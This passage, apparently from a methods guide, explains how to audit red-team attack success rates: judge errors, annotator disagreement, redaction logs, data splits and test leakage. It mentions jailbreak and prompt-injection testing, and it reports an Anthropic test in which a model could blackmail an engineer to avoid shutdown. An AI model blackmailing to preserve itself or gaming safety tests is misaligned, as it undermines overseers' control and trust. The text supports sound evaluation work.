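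The corrected rate is also uncertain, since sensitivity and the false-positive rate are estimated from hand-labelled answers. Suppose the developer estimated Judge A's error rates from 50 hand-labelled successes and 200 hand-labelled failures. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% interval from 0% to about 3.9% around the corrected 1.3%. Most of the uncertainty about the judge comes from the 200 failures, because the estimated false-positive rate of 1% is based on two false alarms. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find which kind of label would narrow the interval most. In this example, the developer should label more failures.

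The correction can give an impossible negative rate, as it would if the false-positive rate were 3% and the observed rate were 2.0%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a similar correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. In a release review, such a zero should not reassure anyone, because it may mean that the developer measured the judge's errors on answers unlike those in the test.

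A judge that misses most successes causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, points out that a near-zero rate from such a judge is very weak evidence of the true rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines when the correction goes wrong. The correction divides by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, a measure of the judge's quality known as Youden's J. If J is 0.1, an error of half a percentage point in the false-positive rate shifts the corrected rate by about five points. Fiedler also warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. In a test on biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Reusing error rates there could lead a developer to conclude with confidence that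 the worse model was better.

Wan and colleagues' counts show how this could happen in a red-team test. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 successful attacks on Llama 2 (77%) but 10 of 26 on Llama 3 (38%). If a developer corrected both models' scores with the pooled error rates, the corrected attack success rates would be 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3. The hand-labelled rates were 4.2% and 5.0%, so the correction would make an already misleading comparison worse. A developer therefore needs hand labels on answers from the system under review, even if it has validated the judge on an earlier system.

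### Why careful annotators disagree

The correction treats hand labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that some rule settles their disputes, which is a lot to assume for safety labels.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, attribute disagreement among annotators to misunderstood tasks, ambiguous rules and differing values. They fitted simple models to each annotator's labels to find which features of a conversation led that person to call it unsafe. One dataset had 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some annotators marked a conversation as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to rate the chatbot's reply. Better instructions and quality checks would fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, and the rules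 didn't say whether that was acceptable, so the rule needs rewriting. Some differences were between groups of annotators. Millennials, for example, were more likely than older raters to object when the chatbot responded kindly to a claim that the Earth is flat and then moved on. Rewording the rules won't remove that kind of difference, so someone has to decide whose view the score should reflect.

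In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts of middling to high harm, which is where labelling guidance is most needed. People who had experienced more online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, but annotators' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation, while features of the prompts explained 27%. The participants rated requests, so the results may not apply to answers. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that a rater's own habits and moral values predict safety labels better than broad demographic groups do. A panel with the right mix of ages and genders may therefore still have an unusual view of harm.

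The rule for settling disputes between annotators can change a score as much as the judge can. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, pairs of annotators had an average kappa of only 0.31. Among the answers on which both agreed, 17.5% were harmful. A fifth person then labelled 57 of the disputed answers harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. Leaving out the disputed answers had lowered the rate because they were harmful more often than the others.

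The same could happen to the invented 2.0%. Two annotators might agree on 10 successes and 480 failures and disagree on the other 10 answers. The rate would then be 2.0% if the disputes were left out or counted as failures, and 4.0% if they were all counted as successes. The developer should report the number of disputes beside the score.

### When the judge changes between releases

Language-model judges also disagree with each other. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label answers about drugs and weapons, and every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of them, even when both models came from the same company. Replacing one judge with another can therefore change a score even when the tested system hasn't changed.

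Suppose the true success rate in the invented case is 3.0% and the developer uses Judge B, which gives 2.0%. If the developer switches to Judge A, which is better, for the next release, the same 500 answers would give about 3.4%, and the new card would make the system look less secure.

A newer judge isn't reliably stricter or better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient. The newer Gemma was stricter on a set built for the test, but on a broader pool the difference could have been chance. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals in the main pool the same score, but it wrote a different and relevant explanation for each, so a reviewer who read a few of them would probably have noticed nothing wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares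 five pairs of versions and reports a shift in severity in every pair, some stricter and some more lenient. The first paper used research proposals and the second used essays, so neither shows how much safety judgments would change, but both give good reason to check.

The developer may not know that a hosted judge has changed. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers can update or retire models without notice and recommends repeating the validation regularly.

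Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on a fixed set of items, using about 200 calls, before it scores anything important. The developer first checks whether the scores have bunched together, which would make the new judge unusable for that task. The developer then checks the order of the items and, if it has changed by more than the judge's normal variation between runs, has to score the old results again. If only the general level of the scores has moved, an adjustment is enough. For a red-team test, the fixed set should contain hand-labelled successes from earlier tests as well as borderline answers, since 200 random answers at a 2% success rate would include only about four successes. If the old judge is still available, the developer can also run both judges on the current release and publish both scores.

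Adding judges is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Yang and colleagues asked a small model to choose the better of two answers. Using the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model repeated its mistakes. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. In the *Coin Flip* audit, judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

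### Sampling and relabelling the answers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to validate automated judges against human labels on a representative sample. This is sound advice for most tests, but a representative sample of red-team answers may contain very few successful attacks.

Many teams check only the answers that the judge flagged. *Coin Flip* did this to save effort. People labelled 6,642 answers that one automated judge had called harmful, and by the paper's counts only 1,437 (22%) were. Four other judges then did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. These results are worse than those in Wan and colleagues' test, probably in large part because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, which are the easy cases. Checking only flagged answers finds false alarms, but it can't show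 how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

In the invented case, the reviewer should relabel all 10 flagged answers and at least some of the 490 rejected ones. Suppose 6 of the 10 hold up, and a random sample of 98 rejected answers contains one missed success. Because the sample is a fifth of the rejected answers, that one miss represents about five, so the estimate is 11 successes in 500, or 2.2%. This estimate is fragile because it depends on a single miss. The reviewer has confirmed seven successes (1.4%), but one miss in 98 is also compatible with about 25 misses in all 490, which would put the rate at roughly 6%.

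I would read every answer in a test this small. At two minutes per answer, 500 answers take one person about 17 hours, which is little work for a release decision. Wan and colleagues' results suggest a more selective approach for larger tests. All eight of their judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers. One of those judges, Llama Guard 3, missed only three successes, so the 918 can't have contained more than three. A person who labelled just the other 122 answers would have found at least 45 of the 48 successes. The reviewer can therefore run several different judges, label every answer that any of them flags, and add a random sample of the rest in case all the judges miss the same kind of success.

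The sample should cover each kind of harm and each language tested. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint government test in ten languages. Automated and human verdicts differed most in Japanese and Telugu, so a judge validated only in English could have badly distorted the scores in those languages. Tests of AI agents need even more human reading, because the harm may lie in a sequence of actions. The UK AI Security Institute says judge models can give a rough indication in these tests but can't yet reliably replace people.

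*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, is a useful model for organising the work. The study used a 5% sample of 3,000 answers, balanced across harm categories, languages and tested models. Eighteen bilingual annotators followed guidelines that matched the judge's prompt, with definitions and examples of each label. Some answers were labelled by more than one person, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The judge's average kappa against the human labels was 0.64.

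Relabellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because it may influence them. They should first label independently, using the developer's guidance, so that any difference from the published labels reflects how people applied the rules. If the reviewer thinks the guidance itself is too lenient, a second pass under stricter rules can show how much the guidance affects the result. The reviewer should keep the two results separate, because a rate that rises from 2.0% to 4.0% under new rules doesn't mean the developer's judge made mistakes.

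## Sensitive fields: what to remove, what to restrict and who may see it

Suppose the developer in the invented case shares its prompts with an outside researcher but withholds 50 of the 500 because they ask for detailed help with weapons. Those 50 produced 6 of the 10 successes, a rate of 12%. The researcher tests the other 450, gets 4 successes and reports an attack success rate of 0.9%, less than half the 2.0% on the card. Both figures are correct, but the researcher's excludes the withheld prompts.

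If the developer had picked the 50 prompts at random, the chance of including six or more of the ten successes would be about 1 in 9,000. But developers withhold prompts because the prompts are dangerous, and one that works is more dangerous than one that fails. Redaction can also raise the score. If the system had special protection against weapons requests and refused all 50, the researcher would find 10 successes in 450, or 2.2%.

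### Six kinds of sensitive field

A sensitive field is a part of a data item that is personal, confidential, hazardous or illegal to share. A developer can delete it, mask it with a placeholder or a code, substitute invented material of the same kind, or keep the original and restrict who may see it. The table shows how each choice affects later checks.

| Field | Deletion | Masking | Substitution | Restricted access |
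|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details | An attack on a particular person may stop making sense | The system may react to the placeholder | An invented person has no real details to leak | Approved reviewers can repeat the test |
| Protected characteristics, such as race or age | Nobody can compare results between groups | Broad bands allow a rough comparison | Invented profiles test only the reaction to a stated trait | Reviewers can compare groups and publish totals |
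| User conversations | The test loses real attacks | The remaining details may still identify the user | A rewrite loses the user's wording | Approved reviewers can read the whole exchange |
| Annotators' identities | Nobody can tell whether one person gave all the unusual labels | A fixed code keeps each person's labels together | An invented name works like a code | Reviewers can confirm qualifications |
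| Hazardous answers | Nobody can check the judge's verdict | The cut may remove what the judge assessed | A harmless example shows only the format | A vetted expert can relabel the answer |
| Material illegal to possess | Often unavoidable, after any report the law requires | An altered copy may still be illegal | A synthetic version may be illegal too | An authorised body has to hold the data and run the test |

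The developer should run tests on the original prompts and mask personal details only in the copy it shares, because masking can change the result. Consider a prompt designed to extract a real person's home address. If "[NAME]" replaces the person's name, the system will probably return a clarifying question, and the judge will record a failed attack. If an invented name replaces it, the system has no address to reveal. Masking can also hide contamination, because a search of the training data for the masked prompt may miss an unmasked copy.

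The developer usually has to remove personal details from a dataset before training, since the model may memorise them. The dataset record should then include the removal rule and an estimate of how many names it missed.

Removing names from user conversations is rarely enough to protect people's privacy. A user who mentions a job, a small town and a rare illness may be easy to identify without a name. Users also mention other people, who never agreed to have their information shared. Cutting every such detail can make an attack that builds up over several messages impossible to follow, so these conversations are better suited to restricted access than to heavy editing.

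Annotators need protection too, particularly if they label material from violent or extremist groups. Reviewers usually need only a fixed code, such as "A3", to calculate agreement and check whether one person's labels differ from everyone else's. The code gives less protection on a small panel. In the invented labelling guidance, a chemist labels the chemical topics, so anyone who knows the team could work out who that is. The shared copy can instead describe the annotator as having "relevant scientific training".

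Protected characteristics are the hardest fields to handle because deleting them protects privacy but prevents anyone from checking for discrimination. The developer can keep them in a separate file, calculate results for each group and release only those results. Very small groups still need care, since a rate for a group of two people may reveal something about both.

### What the redaction log should contain

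A redaction log lists every difference between the data the developer tested and the data it shared. In this case, the log would explain the researcher's 0.9% figure.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Items affected | 50 of 500 prompts, withheld with their answers; the other 450 unchanged |
| Identifiers | The same item numbers as in the item-level results |
| Reason | Detailed requests for help with weapons |
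| Selection rule | Every prompt with a "high" rating under version 2 of the hazard policy |
| Decision | Red-team lead and a weapons specialist, 18 September 2026, three days before the test |
| Text sent to the system | The original wording of all 500 prompts |
| Result for the withheld prompts | 6 successes in 50 (12%) |
| Result for the shared prompts | 4 successes in 450 (0.9%) |
| Original file | Held by the red-team lead; hash supplied |
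| Access | Vetted reviewers, on the developer's premises |

The two results let the researcher compare 0.9% with the developer's own figure for the same 450 prompts, and they add up to the published total. If the log gave only the number of missing prompts, the researcher could only calculate a range for the overall rate, from 0.8% (4 ÷ 500) if none of the 50 had succeeded to 10.8% (54 ÷ 500) if all of them had. That range includes the card's 2.0%, but also a rate five times as high.

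The selection rule and the date show whether the results influenced the choice. A developer might sensibly withhold every prompt that worked, to keep working attacks from the public. In the invented case, that would remove all ten successes, and the researcher would probably report a success rate close to 0%. Even though each redaction was reasonable, the shared prompts would be almost useless for estimating how often the system fails.

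The log's explanation for the gap is still unproven because it relies on the developer's word for the six successes. A reviewer with access to the original file should rerun all 50 prompts, since a random sample of ten would have about a 24% chance of including none of the six.

### Three audiences

A detailed log can help an attacker. Someone who read this one would learn that weapons requests succeed far more often than the rest, so the developer needs more than one version of the log. ISED's guidance, part of a series by members of the international evaluation network, makes openness the default and divides readers into three audiences. The public gets enough information to understand the result with little risk of misuse. Trusted actors, such as governments and independent oversight bodies, may get more sensitive information under suitable controls. The system's developer or owner may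 need the full findings, including vulnerabilities, to fix them.

Some hazardous datasets can't be published at all. For these, ISED calls for evaluators to describe how they built and validated the dataset, and to provide metadata and, possibly, synthetic examples. It also allows evaluators, in limited cases, to share the contents with recipients they have vetted who have a legitimate need for them.

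The advice on jailbreaks is stricter about publication. Evaluators should withhold anything in the metrics, procedure or test set that could help an attacker, after considering what a reader could infer from the rest. They can send the methods securely to the developer or to a government institute. ISED also recommends keeping some items private to prevent contamination. The log should record that reason in a separate entry.

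In the invented case, the public might learn that the developer withheld 50 prompts for safety reasons and that they accounted for 6 of the 10 successes, without learning the topic. A government reviewer could also get the topic, the item-level results and supervised access to the prompts. The developer's engineers would get everything, since they have to fix the six failures.

ISED doesn't specify what the metadata should contain, so a developer could follow the advice without reporting how many of the withheld items succeeded. A release review should require that number. Synthetic examples can't replace it, because they show what the prompts look like but not how often the originals work. Examples that are safe to publish are also probably easier for the system to refuse.

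### A published score on images that nobody can share

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to possess in most countries, so a developer can't resolve a disputed score in the usual way, by sending the reviewer the test data. On 16 November OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image contains CSAM. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives reports of CSAM, gave OpenAI access-controlled data from past cases for training and evaluation.

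Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the card covers the classifier's design, intended use and categories, with basic details of the data. It also shows the trade-off between precision (the share of flagged images that are abusive) and recall (also called sensitivity). OpenAI breaks the results down by estimated age, race and sex.

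The main signal performed much worse on abusive images tagged as showing Black people. It flagged 61.3% of them, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images in that group, about two and a half to four times the rate in the others (9.7% to 15.5%). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even with only 100 images tagged "Black", a 95% interval around 61.3% would run from roughly 50% to 70%.

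An overall score could easily have hidden this disparity. If a tenth of the images carried that tag and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, its overall recall would be about 85%. Deleting the race tags for privacy would have made the disparity impossible to find. OpenAI could publish the disparity without releasing any images.

Rodriguez and colleagues welcome the disclosure and ask OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. They point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the tags are a crude guide to which images are difficult for the classifier. Their conclusion about children's safety depends on whether the test images resemble the abuse that occurs. No other developer of such classifiers publishes a card, so nobody can say whether the alternatives are better. The problem may well be common. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness,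 and Purpose in Mind* describes University of Bristol research that found detection tools often do worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds.

ROOST, a nonprofit that builds free safety tools, lists other weaknesses in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). According to ROOST, the card reports poorer performance on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested video. The card also includes a warning that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

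That difference can be large. A hypothetical classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On a test set where half the images are abusive, 99.9% of its flags are correct. On a website where one image in 10,000 is abusive, only about 8% of its flags are correct. A company that planned its human review from the test-set figure would have far too few reviewers.

OpenAI also evaluated its classifier on images users uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports an estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images would therefore be about twice as likely to contain abuse (1 ÷ 0.52 is about 1.9). But the comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both tools miss.

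Three companies tested the classifier early, but their results can't be compared because each measured something different. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children, which measures recall on one kind of material.

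The praise for the card comes from people with some stake in it. OpenAI launched the classifier with support for Coop, ROOST's review tool. Camille François, ROOST's founding president, and Margaret Mitchell, who helped invent model cards, are both co-authors of the article by Rodriguez and colleagues. They still featured the worst result prominently, and the figures matter regardless of who highlights them.

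The new classifier still lacks an independent check. A reviewer can't test it by collecting confirmed abuse images, since that would mean possessing them. OpenAI also tells developers never to submit known abuse material to its moderation service, and only approved organisations may use the new classifier. The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of detection tools.

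*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, April 2026) proposes that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a verified test set on a closed server. Developers would submit their models, and the body would return results in a standard format, broken down by type of content, demographic group and origin, without giving anyone the images. This would also stop each company from choosing its own test. Developers would have to trust the body with their models. Outsiders would have to trust its labels, so the test set would need its own dataset record and labelling guidance.

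François and colleagues answer the objection that publishing weaknesses helps offenders evade detection. They argue that offenders find weaknesses anyway, while safety teams need to know about them to add other protections. This argument is persuasive for a recall figure covering a broad group, but less so for a working jailbreak, which an attacker can copy and use immediately.

The same arrangement would work for the 50 withheld prompts in the hypothetical case. A government institute could keep them, run them against each release and report the number of successes, which outsiders could add to their own results from the other 450.

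### European rules on sensitive personal data in testing

Checks for unequal performance often require data that European law protects most strongly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), developers need a specific exception to use "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not special categories, but developers still need an ordinary legal basis to use them when they relate to an identifiable person.

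The EU's AI Act contains an exception for finding and correcting bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it from Article 10(5) of the 2024 text to Article 4a. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

Article 4a(1), as it appears in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, allows providers of high-risk systems to "exceptionally" process special categories of data as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The legal class of high-risk systems includes many used in hiring and credit scoring. Providers must have safeguards for people's rights and meet several conditions, one of which is that bias could not be effectively detected and corrected with other data, including synthetic data.

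According to the Council of the EU's summary, the Commission's proposal would have let providers and deployers of all AI systems and models use such data for this purpose. In January, according to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies recommended a clearly limited scope, strict necessity and strong safeguards. Paragraph 1 includes the strict-necessity test. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the final law extends the legal basis for some bias checks, so a developer whose system is not high-risk should get advice on whether the rest of the article covers it. The amendment also moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

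The exception is for bias, so it does not generally allow a developer to keep sensitive data for red-team tests. If some of the 500 invented prompts mention the health of real people, Article 4a would not justify keeping those details merely to measure how often attacks succeed. If the developer wants to know whether attacks work more often when the target belongs to a particular ethnic group, it can usually write matching prompts about invented people, so the synthetic-data condition would be hard to meet. A developer has a stronger case when it needs to measure how well a system recognises real people's faces or voices, because the system may make different errors on invented data.

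Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2(8) still exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a system reaches the market or enters service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Other EU law, including data protection law, applies in both situations, so a developer that uses real users' conversations in a laboratory test still has to comply with the GDPR. Replacing the users' names with codes doesn't change this if the developer keeps the key.

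The 2024 version of the exception barred other parties from accessing special-category data that a provider used for bias checks. A developer should therefore check the conditions in Article 4a before giving an outside reviewer a file with race or health tags. It may be simpler for the reviewer to write the calculation and the developer to run it on its own machines, releasing only the number of items and errors in each group.

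## Data splits and leakage

In the invented case, 200 of the 500 prompts closely match prompts the developer used in safety training. Those 200 produced 1 success and the other 300 produced 9.

| Prompts in the final test | Number | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close match in the safety-training data | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| No close match | 300 | 9 | 3.0% |
| All | 500 | 10 | 2.0% |

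The card's 2.0% is the correct average, but the attack success rate on unseen prompts is 3.0%. The 0.5% rate on familiar prompts is also useful, because real attackers reuse old jailbreaks and the system resists them well. Most readers will take the 2.0% as a forecast for new attacks, but it also depends on how many familiar prompts the developer included.

Ten successes are too few to prove that training caused the difference. If the match made no difference, there would still be about a 4.5% chance that at most one of the ten would fall among those 200 prompts. A 95% interval around the 3.0% runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%. The familiar prompts may also be weaker attacks. A reviewer can check this by running both groups against a model that never trained on them. If the 200 succeed less often there too, their weakness explains at least part of the gap.

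### Four separate sets

A red-team evaluation needs four sets of data, and overlap between the final test set and each of the other three distorts the result differently.

| Split | Purpose | Effect of an overlap with the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Teaching the model to refuse and training its filters | The attack success rate is too low for new prompts |
| Attack development | Writing attacks and choosing the best | The rate is too high for the chosen attack |
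| Judge calibration | Writing the judge's prompt and setting its cutoff | The judge's errors look rarer than they are |
| Final test | Measuring the score | – |

Leaked items normally raise the score on a test of ability. They can raise or lower a red-team score, so the effects of two overlaps could cancel out and leave a score that looks plausible.

A judge's error rates have to come from answers by the system under review. The developer can write the judge's prompt and set its cutoff using a calibration set, then freeze the judge and have people label a sample of the final answers to measure its errors. If the developer adjusts the judge after seeing those labels, the sample has become calibration data, and the developer needs a new sample to measure the errors.

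### Splitting by family, author, source or date

Splitting prompts at random is the simplest method, but it fails when the prompts come in families of near-copies. Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, with 100 ideas in ten wordings each, and assigns each prompt to training or testing by coin toss. Each test prompt then has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.5⁹) of having at least one other wording of the same idea in the training set, so the model will have trained on almost every idea in the test.

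The remedy is to group the prompts into families first, then assign each whole family to either training or test. This is hard because an attack prompt can belong to two families, one for the harmful request and one for the template around it. For example, ten templates and ten topics make 100 combinations. A developer who wants both the templates and the topics in the test to be new can train on the 25 combinations of five templates and five topics, and test on the 25 combinations of the other five of each. The remaining 50 have to be left out because each pairs a template from one set with a topic from the other.

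| Split by | What the test score estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Success on prompts much like the training ones | Near-copies end up on both sides |
| Family | Success on new ideas from the same authors and sources | Somebody has to decide what counts as a family |
| Author | Success of an attacker the system hasn't met | Authors borrow from the same public posts |
| Source | Success on a collection the system hasn't met | Collections copy from each other |
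| Date | Success of later attacks | People repost old attacks under new dates |

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much splitting data by source affects the scores of malicious-prompt detectors, which might serve as input filters. It used about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The score was the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Detectors that read the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Across four models, the gap was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

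One likely reason for the gap is that detectors learn features specific to a dataset. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin doesn't claim this explains the gap, though, because removing the features that looked most like shortcuts barely changed the results.

Even a split by source can leave similar data in both the training and test sets. AdvBench and HarmBench are both sets of direct harmful requests. The detector identified 71.1% of the requests when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% with the whole category held out.

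A split by date tests how quickly a safeguard becomes outdated. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of a dataset that runs from February to December 2023. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. A random split would have hidden this increase by mixing the months together. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels largely prevented the increase. The attacks are old, and the team simulated some of the timing from votes on a website, so detectors may become outdated at a different rate now.

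The best example of holding out an attack author is still OpenAI's Astra card, where a held-out attacker produced half of the fixed jailbreak set. A reviewer should ask for the refusal rate on each half, since a combined figure could hide a gap like that between 0.5% and 3.0%. The card is less clear about prompt injection. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and in its internal tests. The model's success rate in resisting indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, but if the same attacker supplied both the training and test attacks, much of that gain may be specific to that attacker.

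### How test data leaks

Leakage is most direct when test items enter the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for this in four public base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and was allowed to keep writing after its answer. Another test item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out its complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

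The team then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which took it from first place among the four models to last. This correction is harsh because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. The equivalent for the invented card is to count all 200 familiar prompts as successful attacks, which gives 41.8% (209 ÷ 500). That is a worst case and a poor estimate, so reporting the two groups separately is more informative.

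*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes of contamination and argues that a private test set closes only the direct one, training on the test items themselves. A model can also train on the documents from which the items were written, on later reports that reveal the outcome, or on so many similar items that the pattern is familiar. For example, an expert writing a red-team test might adapt a "new" prompt from a jailbreak that has been on a public forum for years. The fifth occurs during the test, when an agent with tools finds the answers in its files or on the web. Test writers can't rule that out in advance, so the evaluator has to check the logs of each run.

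A developer can also tune the safeguards on the test without copying any of its items. If engineers set the output filter's threshold by checking which of the 500 answers get through, they are effectively using the test prompts as training data.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) shows how misleading a test score can be when the training data closely resembles the test. Anthropic had a test of fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on good responses to them. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data, but this kind of training brought no improvement on separate automated audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical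 problems, worked as well on the test and better on the audits. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, but the test score is then no longer evidence of how the model behaves more widely.

Choosing the best attack method and measuring its success on the same prompts also overstates its success rate. Suppose a tester tries 20 attack methods on the 500 prompts, and each has an independent 2% chance of success on every prompt. The best of the 20 will score about 3.2% on average by luck alone, but would average 2% on new prompts. The tester should choose the method on the development set and measure it on the final set.

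Prompt selection can also distort a comparison between systems. The attackers behind OpenAI's fixed set were told to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it therefore expected those models to refuse less often. Some of Astra's lead over its predecessors on this test may come from how OpenAI made the prompts.

Even a well-made held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tests several candidate versions on the same set and releases the one with the lowest failure rate, that rate will tend to understate the true one, much as publishing the best of several runs would. With ten candidates that each have a true failure rate of 2.0%, and independent results, the expected measured rate of the released version is about 1.1%. The effect is smaller in practice because real candidates tend to fail on the same prompts. The developer can avoid it by choosing between candidates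 on one set and measuring the chosen version once on another.

Outsiders can seldom tell how often a developer has used a test. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts wondered whether OpenAI had raised certain Astra scores by re-running evaluations under different conditions. This is only a suspicion, but the system card gives readers little information to check it. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the card omits even the number of items in one internal test of factual errors.

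### Finding leaked items

Searching for shared runs of words takes little compute and catches exact copies, but it misses reworded test items. *HARC* (2026), a paper on safety training, reports that one of its training sets overlaps with its attack tests "in topic but not in exact prompt", so near-copies could still be present. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain after a developer removes exact duplicates, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a fairly small model reached GPT-4's level on a benchmark after training on reworded test items.

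Embedding similarity catches more rewording. Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and measures how close two lists are. Fomin's audit used this method and found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them harmless. Prompts from different datasets had an average similarity of 0.545, so a fairly high value doesn't by itself indicate copying. Someone has to pick a threshold and read the pairs on either side of it.

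The threshold can change the result, so the reviewer should see the score at several thresholds. In the invented case, a looser threshold might flag another 100 prompts with 1 success among them. That would leave 200 unseen prompts with 8 successes, or 4.0%.

Both methods require the training data, which usually only the developer has. A check on capability tests may also leave out the red-team attack prompts. One Anthropic system card, for example, puts its decontamination section in the capabilities chapter, so a reviewer should ask whether the check also covered the red-team set.

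A canary string is distinctive text that a test's makers put in its published files. If the string appears in the training data, or the model can complete it, the files have probably leaked. ISED mentions canaries as one way to try to detect leaks, but warns that it is hard to keep any public material out of training. A missing canary is weak evidence that a test hasn't leaked, because anyone can copy the prompts without it.

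*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checks for leakage by getting models to recite test items, which requires no access to the training data. Its strict matching rule misses paraphrases and can also produce false positives. All four models appeared to reproduce 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, but that test is built from pairs of almost identical sentences, so a model could produce a match just by varying the sentence it was given. The method works poorly for red-team prompts because they rarely have a reference answer to match, and a model that has learned to refuse may decline to recite them.

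The remaining method is to compare a model's accuracy on old prompts with its accuracy on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) did this for ten guard models, which classify requests as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. An IBM model's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

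Leakage is one explanation for Qwen3Guard's drop, but the new prompts also differed from the public ones. Many presented harmful requests as business or research, and all but 10 were harmful, while the public set had many more harmless prompts. A guard that tends to let prompts through would do worse on the new set even if it had never seen the public one.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a widely used detector, got a perfect F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on a test that overlaps with public data, and zero on 200 prompts from another set, JailbreakBench. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation, but the detector may have scored zero because its makers didn't build it to find plain harmful requests, which is what JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are. Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector and found that it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and none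 of the plain harmful requests.

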